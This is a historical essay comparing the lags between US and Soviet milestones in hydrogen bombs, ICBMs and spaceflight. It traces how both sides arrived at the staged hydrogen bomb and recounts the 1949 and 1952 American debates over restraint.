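# Near-simultaneous arrivals in Cold War strategic technology races

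## What the two sides were racing to build, and how far apart they arrived

Between 1949 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union each built a hydrogen bomb, a missile that could carry it between continents, an artificial satellite and a crewed spacecraft. They worked separately and mostly in secret, yet the second country reached each goal soon after the first. The gaps between first tests ranged from twenty-three days, for putting a person into space, to about three years, for the hydrogen bomb. The rivalry was part of the Cold War, the political and military hostility between the two former allies that began after 1945 and lasted until about 1990. The rivalry has a large literature, and people who study competition among AI developers have recently returned to it for guidance.

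In a near-tie, two rivals reach the same capability within months or a few years of each other. The lag is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same milestone, such as a first test or a first deployment. A weapon counts as deployed only when a military unit has it ready for use, which may be years after a successful test.

### Bombs, bombers and missiles

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, either uranium-235 or plutonium. Each split releases neutrons that split further nuclei, and if the bomb holds enough material close together for long enough, the chain reaction grows explosively in about a millionth of a second. The bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 were fission weapons. Each had a yield of roughly fifteen to twenty kilotons, where a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT.

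Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually the heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. This happens only at enormous temperatures, which in a 1950s weapon only a fission explosion could produce. In a staged hydrogen bomb, that explosion compresses and ignites a separate fusion stage, which designers can enlarge to raise the yield into the megatons, or millions of tons of TNT. The Soviet device of August 1953 instead packed alternating layers of fission and fusion material into a single unit, so its builders called it the Sloika, or layer cake. It yielded about 400 kilotons, and they found the type very hard to scale up.

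In 1949 only a bomber could carry a nuclear weapon from one country to the other. The trip takes a bomber many hours and the defenders may shoot it down, but its crew can turn back. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, coasts through space in an arc, and hits its target about half an hour after launch. No defence of the period could stop one, and nobody could recall it. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, defines an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as one with a range above 5,500 kilometres.

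When Soviet officials announced their first success in August 1957, they presented the missile as a way to reach distant regions without bombers that modern air defences could shoot down. Siddiqi (2000) reprints the announcement in *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet space programme. American airmen were less sure. Neufeld (1990), in *Ballistic Missiles*, records that General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, the Strategic Air Command, thought a reliable and accurate missile with instant launch would be "the ultimate weapon in the strategic inventory". In the meantime, though, LeMay saw missiles mainly as a way to help bombers get through.

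The early ICBMs could not launch instantly. The first Soviet one, the R-7, took about ten hours to prepare for launch from its normal state, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Atlas, its American counterpart, was quicker, but its crews had to pump liquid oxygen aboard during the countdown because they could not store it in the missile.

### Deterrence and the temptation to strike first

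Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by convincing him that the harm from retaliation would outweigh anything he could gain. It therefore depends on the forces that would survive his attack. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before he can use them. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a first strike to retaliate. A country with many weapons can still deter badly if they are all in the open at places the enemy knows.

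The first operational Atlas missiles, the D model, stood on surface pads and later lay in roofless shelters with no protection against blast, according to the Air Force historian Mark Cleary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*. The E model got an earthen roof that could withstand about 25 pounds per square inch of pressure. Only the F model went underground, in a silo built to withstand 100 pounds per square inch. Bombers parked on airfields were also vulnerable, and some Americans warned that a Soviet surprise attack could catch them there, as Powell (2009) notes in *The Day of the Atlas*. Weapons that are both powerful and vulnerable are most useful to their owner if he fires first, and they give his opponent a reason to do the same. Crisis stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side would gain enough by striking first to be tempted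 to do so in a crisis.

A preventive war is one begun because the balance of power is expected to worsen, even if no enemy attack is in sight. American leaders would have started one if they had gone to war in 1953 on the reasoning that they alone had tested a staged hydrogen bomb, that the Soviet Union would have one in a few years, and that it was better to fight now than later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is made in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. Soviet commanders would have launched one if, in the middle of a crisis, they had become convinced that American bombers were about to take off against them and had fired their few missiles before they lost them. That decision would have depended on what the commanders believed about the next few hours, and hardly at all on the balance of power five years later.

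A short lead leaves the leading country much less time to consider preventive war than a long one does. But it can also leave both countries with small, slow and exposed forces at the same time, which makes pre-emption look attractive. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether near-ties are safer than long leads.

### The dates

The United States had a monopoly on the fission bomb for four years, longer than either side kept the lead at any of the later milestones.

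| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Leader and lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fission test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | United States, 4 years 1 month |
| First staged hydrogen bomb test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | United States, 3 years |
| First air-dropped staged bomb | 20 May 1956 | 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union, 6 months |
| First successful flight of an ICBM, at any distance | 17 December 1957 | 21 August 1957 | Soviet Union, 4 months |
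| First successful long-range flight of an ICBM | 28 November 1958 | 21 August 1957 | Soviet Union, 15 months |
| First ICBM on alert | 31 October 1959 | 15 December 1959 | United States, 6 weeks |
| First satellite | 31 January 1958 | 4 October 1957 | Soviet Union, 4 months |
| First person in space | 5 May 1961 | 12 April 1961 | Soviet Union, 23 days |
| First person in orbit | 20 February 1962 | 12 April 1961 | Soviet Union, 10 months |

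The United States came first in one hydrogen bomb row and the Soviet Union in the other. The American device of November 1952, Mike, proved the staged principle, but it weighed nearly 90 tons according to *Military Effects on Operation REDWING*, and no aircraft could have carried it to a target. A Tu-16 bomber dropped the Soviet bomb in November 1955. It yielded 1.6 megatons, which its designers had reduced from about 3 for safety. The first American drop, a test called Cherokee, came six months later. Physics Today's *Cherokee nuclear test* (2015) gives its yield as 3.8 megatons and adds that a navigation error put the explosion four miles off target.

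The Soviet Union dropped a staged bomb from an aircraft half a year before the United States did. I think that lead mattered little to the military balance, since the United States had tested several multi-megaton devices in the Pacific in 1954 and had begun to stockpile hydrogen bombs for its aircraft that same year. It had not yet tested one by dropping it. If any weapon that burns fusion fuel counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union's layer cake came only nine months after Mike.

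The American lag in missile flights was either four months or fifteen, depending on which Atlas flight is compared with the R-7. According to Siddiqi, the R-7 launched on 21 August 1957 flew 6,500 kilometres from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, where its dummy warhead broke up ten kilometres above the ground. The Atlas flight of 17 December 1957 was a complete success by its own standard, but Cleary's account on the Federation of American Scientists site says engineers expected that early series to travel only 460 nautical miles, or about 850 kilometres. An Atlas first covered the full 5,500 nautical miles of the test range, over 10,000 kilometres, on 28 November 1958.

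A stricter test shifts the Soviet date as well. The R-7 did not have a fully successful flight with a prototype of its real warhead until 29 March 1958, and by that measure the full-range Atlas was eight months behind. The first attempts were closer together: an R-7 failed on 15 May 1957, and the first Atlas failed twenty-seven days later. Siddiqi's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program* introduces a set of papers that includes the official report on the May R-7 launch.

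The dates for the first missile on alert are the least certain in the table. Hallsell, in *The ICBM turns 60*, dates the first Atlas alert to 31 October 1959, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The National Park Service reports that three missiles were deployed there that day, while Cleary reports that one of the three was on alert. The Air Force had accepted the missile on 1 September, and the head of the Strategic Air Command declared it operational about a week later. But the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *This week in history* (2013) dates the initial operational capability of the first Atlas D squadron to March 1961.

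The Soviet dates also conflict. EUCOM lists the R-7 as operational at Plesetsk, the base north of Moscow, on 9 February 1959. That can hardly be right, because builders did not finish the first pad until 15 December, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of launch facilities for R-7-based rockets in Plesetsk*, which also describes the missile as still in development at that point. Another RussianSpaceWeb page gives 15 December as the date the complex became operational. The government formally took the R-7 into service by decree on 20 January 1960, according to *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*, from Russia's Presidential Library.

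The United States led by more than four months if its acceptance date is compared with the Soviet decree. Comparing the first Soviet pad with the first full American squadron puts the Soviet Union ahead by fifteen months, though that sets one launch pad against a whole unit. The evidence is not exact enough to support a lag of six weeks. It is safer to say that around the end of 1959 each country had a very small number of missiles that might have worked. The United States soon had far more launch sites. The National Park Service counts 132 operational Atlas sites by December 1962, whereas the Soviet Union built six launch facilities in all for the R-7 and its improved version, the R-7A.

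The space milestones are partly linked to the missile milestones. Sputnik, the first satellite, weighed 83.6 kilograms and was launched on a slightly modified R-7, with a new payload container in place of the warhead. With the R-7, the Soviet Union achieved two firsts within seven weeks, one in missiles and one in space. Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, orbited the Earth, while Alan Shepard made a fifteen-minute flight that did not reach orbit. The United States did not put a person in orbit until John Glenn's flight, ten months after Gagarin's.

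### What a short lag might change

It is disputed whether these close arrivals caused misperception of the rival, a loss of crisis stability, or a more intense arms race.

Each side can easily misjudge the other's progress when the true gap is small and both programmes are secret. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the R-7, noticed that American delegates to a conference in Washington planned to present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" on 6 October 1957, the day he meant to launch Sputnik. Siddiqi recounts that Korolev took this as a sign of an American launch. KGB officers assured him it was not, but he had his own launch brought forward by two days anyway. The Americans made a far larger error about Soviet missiles, the "missile gap", which lasted from 1957 to 1961.

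It is hard to separate how the lag between the two sides affected crisis stability from how the weapons themselves did. Missiles that were unprotected and took hours to prepare would have been tempting targets no matter which side built them first. A near-tie made crises less stable only if it led governments to field such missiles sooner than they otherwise would have, or to misjudge how many the other side had ready.

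The dates in the table cannot by themselves show how much close competition drove the intensity of the arms race, meaning how many weapons each side built and how quickly, because the expectation of a near-tie may have raised spending before either side arrived. The Air Force signed its study contract for what became Atlas in January 1951, and Stalin ordered work on a Soviet intercontinental missile in February 1953, years before either country had a successful flight to respond to. Hallsell reports that American spending on ICBM research and development rose from $161 million to $1.3 billion between 1955 and 1957, which means much of the increase came before Sputnik. Fear of a close rival was already influencing the American program. Neufeld lists intelligence reports of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet hydrogen test of August 1953, among the reasons Trevor Gardner, the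 Air Force official who pushed Atlas hardest, put speed ahead of economy.

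## How both sides invented the staged hydrogen bomb

Both countries spent years on an unworkable hydrogen bomb design before finding one that worked. Physicists later called the first design the Classical Super. Edward Teller, the physicist who led American research on fusion weapons, had pursued it since 1942. It was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium with a fission bomb at one end. The fission bomb would heat the nearest deuterium until it fused, the heat from that fusion would ignite the next part of the fuel, and so on down the cylinder. If it had worked, its builders could have made the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium.

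### The American route

*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) reconstructs how the Super design failed, mainly from a secret history written in May 1952 by Hans Bethe, who had led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, during the war. In 1950, within months of President Truman's order to continue the work, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that the Super needed far more tritium to start fusion than Teller's group had assumed. The design used tritium because a mixture of tritium and deuterium fuses at a lower temperature than deuterium alone. But making a kilogram of tritium meant giving up about 70 kilograms of plutonium that the same reactors could have made, enough for more than a dozen fission bombs.

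Ulam and Enrico Fermi then studied whether the burning would spread once it began. They concluded that it probably would not, because the deuterium would lose heat faster than fusion could replace it. Bethe wrote that the work of 1950 had shown "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program" to be wrong.

Compression solved the problem because dense fuel loses its energy more slowly, so it can keep burning, and it needs much less tritium. Teller had seen for years that compression might help, but the only way he knew to achieve it was with chemical explosives, which were much too weak. Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using the shock wave from a fission bomb to compress a separate charge. Teller proposed using the bomb's radiation instead, with a heavy casing around both parts to hold the radiation in while it squeezed the fusion fuel. The use of radiation to carry energy between two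 separate stages is the Teller–Ulam idea.

Bethe thought that luck played a large part in the American invention. Los Alamos was already preparing a test called George, in which a fission bomb would ignite a very small amount of fusion fuel. The designers had three ways of carrying energy from the bomb to the fuel, and they happened to choose radiation. Teller extrapolated from that choice to the staged design.

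The Mike test of November 1952 released more than 10 megatons. The device was far too heavy to drop because its liquid deuterium fuel needed bulky refrigeration equipment. For the Castle tests of 1954, the Americans switched to a solid fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium that needs no refrigeration. The first of these tests, Bravo, released about 15 megatons on 1 March.

### The Soviet route

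Much of what historians know about the Soviet route comes from German Goncharov, a weapons physicist who joined the programme in 1952 and later worked on its history. His *Thermonuclear Milestones* draws on Russia's presidential and ministry archives and mentions that he helped to develop the 1955 bomb. His dates are the best available, but his judgements about who was ahead call for more caution.

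Soviet leaders learned of the Classical Super from spies in 1945, and in June 1946 a team under Yakov Zel'dovich began to study a version they called the Tube. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British delegation, handed a Soviet officer in London a detailed description of the American project. Stalin's government took the papers as evidence that the Americans were making major advances. In June it ordered a second team, under Igor Tamm, to check and refine Zel'dovich's calculations, as Goncharov recounts in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. Tamm's team included Andrei Sakharov, then 27.

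Within a few months Sakharov had thought of the layer cake, a design that placed uranium next to the fusion fuel so that neutrons from fusion would split more uranium. His colleague Vitaly Ginzburg soon proposed the lithium compound as the fuel. Teller had invented a similar bomb, the Alarm Clock, in 1946 but lost interest because he could not increase its yield indefinitely. The Soviet government ordered work on both the Tube and the layer cake on 26 February 1950, four weeks after Truman announced his own decision, and gave the layer cake priority. Officials wanted a test in June 1952, then in March 1953, but it took place on 12 August 1953. Fission supplied roughly 80% of the bomb's 400 kilotons and fusion the rest.

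People have argued ever since about whether this was a true hydrogen bomb. Bethe, who led the American analysis of its fallout, called it "a big boosted fission weapon", meaning a fission bomb that uses some fusion to make its fission more efficient. In *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990), he insisted that the Soviet Union had therefore been three years behind, not the ten months people often cited. In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017), Wellerstein and Geist are more generous. They point out that Mike also got about 80% of its energy from fission, so the fusion share cannot determine whether a weapon counts as a hydrogen bomb. They also quote J. Carson Mark, an American weapons designer, who saw no reason not to call the layer cake a hydrogen bomb.

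The better objection is that nobody could make the layer cake much more powerful. After the test, Sakharov promised a version with a higher yield, and in November 1953 the government ordered one. Wellerstein and Geist report that by the middle of 1954 the designers could see that a layer cake small enough to deliver would have trouble exceeding a megaton without a lot of expensive tritium. They eventually prepared a version with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons but never tested it. Mike's principle allowed almost unlimited yields, so it makes sense to compare Mike with the Soviet test of 1955, even though the layer cake was a usable weapon and Mike was not.

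The Tube had also failed by then. Zel'dovich's group and another proved that the burning could not spread along it, and in December 1953 the weapons laboratory at Sarov decided to drop it. On 14 January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov sent Yuli Khariton, the laboratory's scientific head, a memo with a sketch of a heavy box that held an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a layer cake at the other. Wellerstein and Geist treat the memo as the first record of the Soviet staged design. Goncharov shows in *The Race Accelerates* that the idea was still incomplete. The two physicists expected gases from the first explosion to compress the second charge, and they deliberately left the earlier burst of radiation out of their calculation. Their idea was at roughly the same stage as Ulam's when he first went to see Teller.

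They and their colleagues found the rest in March and April 1954. Sakharov later called radiation compression the "Third Idea", the first two being the layers and the lithium fuel. In December the laboratory decided to build a test device, RDS-37, which it tested the following November. Goncharov reports that its yield was within about 10% of the prediction, whereas American predictions for their 1954 tests had been off by a factor of two or more. RDS-37 used about a quarter as much nuclear explosive material as the big layer cake, and the Soviet Union soon dismantled the few big layer cakes it had built.

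### The lag in ideas

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Leader and lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered single-stage design | 1946 | September–October 1948 | United States, about 2 years |
| Proposal to compress the fusion charge with a separate fission bomb | Early 1951 | January 1949 | Soviet Union, 2 years |
| Recognition that the Classical Super, or Tube, would fail | By the end of 1950 | December 1953 | United States, 3 years |
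| Staged bomb with compression by radiation | Early 1951 | March–April 1954 | United States, 3 years |
| First test of a staged bomb | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | United States, 3 years |

Each country took about twenty months to get from the complete idea to a test, so the three-year gap between the tests already existed between the ideas. Goncharov's claim that the layer cake more than closed the gap is true only of bombs that an aircraft could drop. The layer cake had given the Soviet Union a supply of enriched lithium fuel and experience in calculating how that fuel behaved, so its first staged device could also be a weapon. The United States did not begin building a plant to enrich lithium until May 1952.

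In January 1949, in his first report on the layer cake, Sakharov mentioned that an additional plutonium charge might compress it beforehand, two years before Ulam had a similar idea. He then set the idea aside for five years. Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had already included a version of radiation compression in a 1946 patent. In *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, De Geer (2018) remarks that both countries had all the main components well before they put them together. He blames the delay on Teller's attachment to the Classical Super and Sakharov's to the layer cake.

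The dates mostly support De Geer, although the Tube was partly responsible for the Soviet delay. The Americans found the right design within months of giving up on the Classical Super, and the Soviet physicists found it within about four months of giving up on the Tube. The Soviets had held on to the Tube for three years longer, which is about the length of their lag. Two cases cannot prove that abandoning a bad design leads quickly to a good one, but any explanation of the Soviet bomb has to account for the timing of the breakthrough.

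### What Fuchs gave away

In 1952, before either country had tested a staged bomb, Bethe and Teller argued in secret memoranda about whether the Soviet Union could have got the idea from Fuchs. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes both men at length. Bethe thought the new American designs were almost the opposite of those of 1946, the year Fuchs left Los Alamos, so a Soviet programme that followed Fuchs would have wasted its effort. Teller replied that the main principle of radiation implosion had already been presented at a conference in the spring of 1946, which Fuchs attended and Bethe did not. He considered the invention of 1951 "a relatively slight modification" of ideas from that time.

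Teller had a reason to belittle his own invention. If the last step was easy, then J. Robert Oppenheimer and others who had failed to support Teller's work after the war had squandered an American lead. Bethe, who called the invention a stroke of genius, had a reason to see it as hard and partly accidental, since that would mean Oppenheimer and the others had been right to doubt Teller's early schemes.

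The Soviet archives support Teller's account of what Fuchs knew and Bethe's account of what the Soviet Union did with it. The papers of March 1948 described an igniter for the Classical Super in which radiation from a fission bomb compressed a small quantity of fusion fuel. This was very close to the principle of the staged bomb. But Zel'dovich's team thought a shock wave could ignite the Tube well enough, so they kept Fuchs's more complicated version as a backup and never analysed it. They continued working on the Tube for more than five years after the papers arrived, much as Bethe had guessed.

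The papers had more influence as a warning about the Americans. They led Stalin's government to set up Tamm's team, which brought Sakharov into work on the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs therefore probably did shorten the lag, though in a way that neither Teller nor Bethe was arguing about.

Somebody may nevertheless have remembered Fuchs's igniter in 1954. Gorelik proposes one version of this in *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, published in Scientific American. He thinks that Sakharov, who had never seen the papers, worked out for himself that radiation could compress the fusion fuel. In this account, Zel'dovich then recognised the idea he had passed over six years earlier and added some details without naming their source. This would explain why Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that several people had apparently had the Third Idea simultaneously.

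Sakharov may have known more than this, however. Officials refused to let Tamm see the intelligence in March 1949, but a year later Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and the nuclear project, had the 1948 material sent to the Academy of Sciences for Tamm to study. Goncharov also infers from the plans of a June 1949 conference that Sakharov had heard about the igniter schemes by then. Sakharov may therefore have learned of Fuchs's idea without reading the papers or knowing their source.

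### Fallout and the unnamed spy

Hirsch and Mathews suggested that the Americans had given the idea away by testing it. In highly compressed fuel, heavy atoms absorb an unusual number of neutrons and turn into isotopes that do not occur in nature. These isotopes end up in the fallout. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris from Mike. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have worked out from such debris that the fuel had been strongly compressed, which he called "the key to the whole business". He also thought the Soviet Union would have needed about three years to build a bomb from that clue. Hirsch and Mathews admitted they did not know whether Soviet scientists had found it.

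Documents released later make it unlikely that the Soviets learned the staged design from the fallout of the American Mike test. A month after Mike, Beria wrote that the Americans seemed to have tested devices related to the layer-cake type, which was wrong. Fourteen months after Mike, Zel'dovich and Sakharov were still planning to compress the second charge with gas. The debris could have revealed only that compression was used, and Sakharov had already proposed compression in 1949. They lacked the idea of using radiation, and Bethe's account of the isotopes does not explain how fallout would have revealed it.

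A Russian physics journal translated the Hirsch and Mathews article in 1991 in the hope that Soviet weapons designers would respond. The journal later published a history by Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996), *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. Khariton always insisted that the hydrogen bomb was a Soviet invention. He had an interest in saying so, but he is more credible because he also acknowledged that the first Soviet fission bomb was a copy of the American one.

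The American tests may have helped in a simpler way, by showing that a workable design existed. Goncharov argues that accounts of Bravo did this, because the explosion was too powerful for a layer cake and the Tube had already been ruled out, so the Americans must have had a two-stage design. Gorelik objects in Scientific American that there is no evidence that anybody in the Soviet project drew this comparison in 1954. Goncharov was working in Sakharov's group that spring, so his view deserves some weight. But Soviet physicists began looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before Mike, and the memo of January 1954 came six weeks before Bravo. News of Bravo probably made them work harder on an approach they had already chosen.

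In their book *The Nuclear Express*, Thomas Reed, a former bomb designer and Secretary of the Air Force, and Danny Stillman, a former head of intelligence at Los Alamos, blamed a second spy, whom they did not name. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009), they described an American who grew up abroad, worked at Los Alamos during the war, later became closely involved with the hydrogen bomb, and had since died. Stillman took his suspicions to the FBI in the 1990s, but nothing came of them.

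Their case rests largely on Soviet veterans' disagreement over who deserved the credit. One veteran, Lev Feoktistov, thought the Third Idea had come too suddenly to be wholly Soviet. He knew of no drawings or accurate data from outside, but he believed a few words from a well-placed spy would have been enough for physicists as good as Sakharov and Zel'dovich.

Wellerstein and Geist reject the espionage theory. They found no sign in the declassified papers that Soviet scientists had any insight into American designs. Even after building their own two-stage bomb, those scientists did not know whether the American ones worked the same way, which a spy deep inside the American programme could have told them. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Soviet security services would surely have claimed credit if they could, to discredit Sakharov once he became a dissident. That argument is weaker, since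 intelligence services often prefer to protect their sources.

There is also a rumour that the Americans drew on Soviet work. Arnold Kramish, a liaison between the American nuclear programme and the CIA, told De Geer that he had given Ulam intelligence about Soviet compression experiments shortly before the breakthrough of 1951, and that he believed it led to Ulam's idea. De Geer offers no evidence beyond Kramish's account.

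### From the layer cake to the Third Idea

The declassified papers fit best with a Soviet invention that grew out of the layer cake, which Sakharov and his colleagues had been working on since 1948. The layer cake's main weakness was that chemical explosives could not compress it enough, and anyone who spent years on that problem would eventually look for another way to compress it. In the memo of January 1954, Zel'dovich and Sakharov proposed using an atomic bomb to implode a layer cake. As Wellerstein and Geist point out, a layer cake without its chemical explosives and with a few simplifications is essentially the second stage of a staged bomb.

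The layer cake also wasted some of their time. Goncharov complains that the government's November 1953 order kept theorists working on the large single-stage version after it had stopped looking promising. Officials postponed its test only in July 1955.

No known document from the crucial weeks of March and April 1954 describes the discovery. Goncharov says the work moved too fast for anyone to write a report that would establish who had the idea first. In the earliest account, a progress report from August 1954 that is still partly secret, Sakharov and his colleague Yuri Romanov credit a team effort. Romanov recalled Sakharov calling the theorists together to explain how radiation would reflect from heavy walls, but Viktor Adamskii remembered Zel'dovich bursting into his study to say they should release radiation from the first bomb. Historians therefore cannot rule out a hint from abroad,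 though the Soviet physicists do not seem to have needed one.

Russia has also not released the number and order of the layers in the 1953 bomb, and the United States still withholds parts of Bethe's 1952 history and of his panel's report on the Soviet test.

### Britain, China and France

Three more countries later built staged bombs, knowing from the start that it was possible. Britain tested one in November 1957, five years after its first fission bomb. China took two years and eight months (October 1964 to June 1967), and France took eight and a half years (February 1960 to August 1968). Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists got the idea of compression from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them. The timing is plausible, since the two years between the Soviet test and Britain's are slightly longer than either superpower took to go from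 idea to test. The French received no such debris and at first collected fallout only on the ground. Differences in money and priorities also affected these intervals, but France's slow progress suggests the idea remained hard to find even after others had shown that it worked. China's speed suggests the opposite, and Bethe said he had no explanation for it.

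## Whether the United States could have waited on the hydrogen bomb

When the Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in August 1949, nobody in either country knew how to build a workable hydrogen bomb. American officials had to decide whether to rush to build one anyway, for fear that the Soviet Union would do so first or at the same time. The test had badly shaken them, even though most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to make a fission bomb, and it had needed just over four. Herbert York, the physicist who first directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that nearly everyone in Washington treated the test as a great surprise. Many officials had forgotten the prediction or had never heard it.

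### The argument of 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear work, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to start an all-out effort on the Super. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer in the chair. They wanted more plutonium and uranium-235, more bombs for battlefield use, and a test of a boosted fission bomb, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

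They all opposed an all-out effort on the Super, although they thought "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and to devastate hundreds of square miles, but they doubted it would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs did.

The members disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment. They wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. Oppenheimer conceded at his 1954 security hearing that this meant opposing the programme itself and not merely a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon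 just as strongly but wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) adds that Fermi reluctantly accepted that the United States would have to build the Super if the Soviet Union did.

Both groups had considered what would happen if the Soviet Union went ahead. The majority argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of fission bombs as with a Super of its own. Fermi and Rabi agreed about retaliation, and also thought the United States could very probably detect another country's work once it reached testing. The case for restraint therefore depended on the fission stockpile being enough for retaliation, not on trusting Stalin.

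Teller, Ernest Lawrence of the University of California and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb. Their allies included people in the Defense Department and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. As York summarises their case, the Soviet Union was bound to get the bomb eventually, so renouncing it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. Strauss told Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the bomb on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb when the United States did not. They worried less about losing a nuclear war than about Soviet threats and the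 effect on American and allied morale, which a stock of fission bombs might not offset.

Several scientists in the debate had changed their positions. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Conant had supported work on the Super, with some doubts, from early 1947 until the Soviet test, and then turned against it. Lawrence had opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945 but was now campaigning for it. The shock of losing the monopoly convinced some of them that the race had to stop and others that the United States had to move faster. Teller was the most consistent. He had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that they could only delay it by some years.

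### Truman's decision

The commissioners told Truman that they could not settle the question themselves, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949) report. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reports that two favoured the crash programme, two opposed it and one was undecided, whereas York reports that a majority sided with the chairman, David Lilienthal, against it. Lilienthal feared that the programme would hide how far American policy already depended on weapons of mass destruction, and would end perhaps the last good chance of finding another course.

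Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. On 31 January 1950 Acheson and Johnson recommended going ahead, over Lilienthal's objections. Time reports that the three men discussed whether Fuchs, who had just confessed, might have given the Soviet Union a head start. But the Joint Chiefs had reached their view before anyone in Washington knew of the confession. In the usual account of the meeting that followed, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and replied that the United States had no choice.

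Truman's order was more cautious than the campaigners had hoped. He told the Commission to continue its work on the hydrogen bomb and, as Foster later reminded his colleagues in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, left the Commission and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace together. The only design available, the Classical Super, proved hopeless within the year, but the order committed people and money to the work from which Teller and Ulam's idea emerged.

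### The proposal to postpone Mike

The United States had a second chance to wait in 1952, when the staged design existed but was untested. That April the State Department appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, whose five members included Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military science during the war. On 6 May Bush suggested that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that he meant this as an illustration rather than a firm proposal. The panel still went on to argue for postponing Mike, so that the next president could seek such an agreement before the test made it much harder to reach.

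Bush's offer did not require inspectors inside the Soviet Union, the problem that had defeated every earlier disarmament plan. American instruments could detect a multi-megaton explosion from far outside Soviet territory. A country could still do calculations and build parts in secret. But the advisers of 1949 had pointed out that nobody could be confident in a hydrogen bomb without exploding one, so a ban on tests would achieve much of what a ban on the weapon would.

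The hard part would have been deciding what to ban. Two weeks after Mike, the United States exploded King, a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons that was more powerful than the Soviet layer cake of 1953. Observers could not have distinguished the two by size alone, but they could have by fallout. Wellerstein and Geist report that Bethe's panel found evidence of substantial fusion in the layer cake's debris within weeks. But American boosted bombs also burned fusion fuel, so a ban on all fusion would have stopped a programme that even Oppenheimer's committee favoured. A limit of about one megaton would have been simpler to check. It would have ruled out Mike and the Soviet staged bomb of 1955 while leaving each country a bomb of around half a megaton.

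Officials never reached these details. John Ferguson of the State Department objected at once that a ban without inspection would undermine the American position that disclosure and verification had to come first. In September the department's officials saw no reason to change course. According to a memorandum in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), they believed they already held the initiative on disarmament and had an unusually strong position against the Soviet Union. The Defense Department had spent the year pressing for a bigger hydrogen bomb programme. In October Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, told Acheson and Gordon Dean, the Commission's new chairman, to stop considering postponement.

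The panel had also heard conflicting advice at its June meeting, according to minutes enclosed with *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952). An unnamed specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason for delay. He expected Soviet leaders to pursue the weapon in any case and thought policy statements alone would never persuade them of American good intentions. A scientist disagreed. He thought an American success would greatly stimulate the Soviet programme, and that without one the Soviet Union might not go ahead at all, because he saw the hydrogen bomb as more a weapon of horror than one that would decide a war. Bundy, the panel's secretary, warned Dulles that the minutes made the positions look sharper than they had been.

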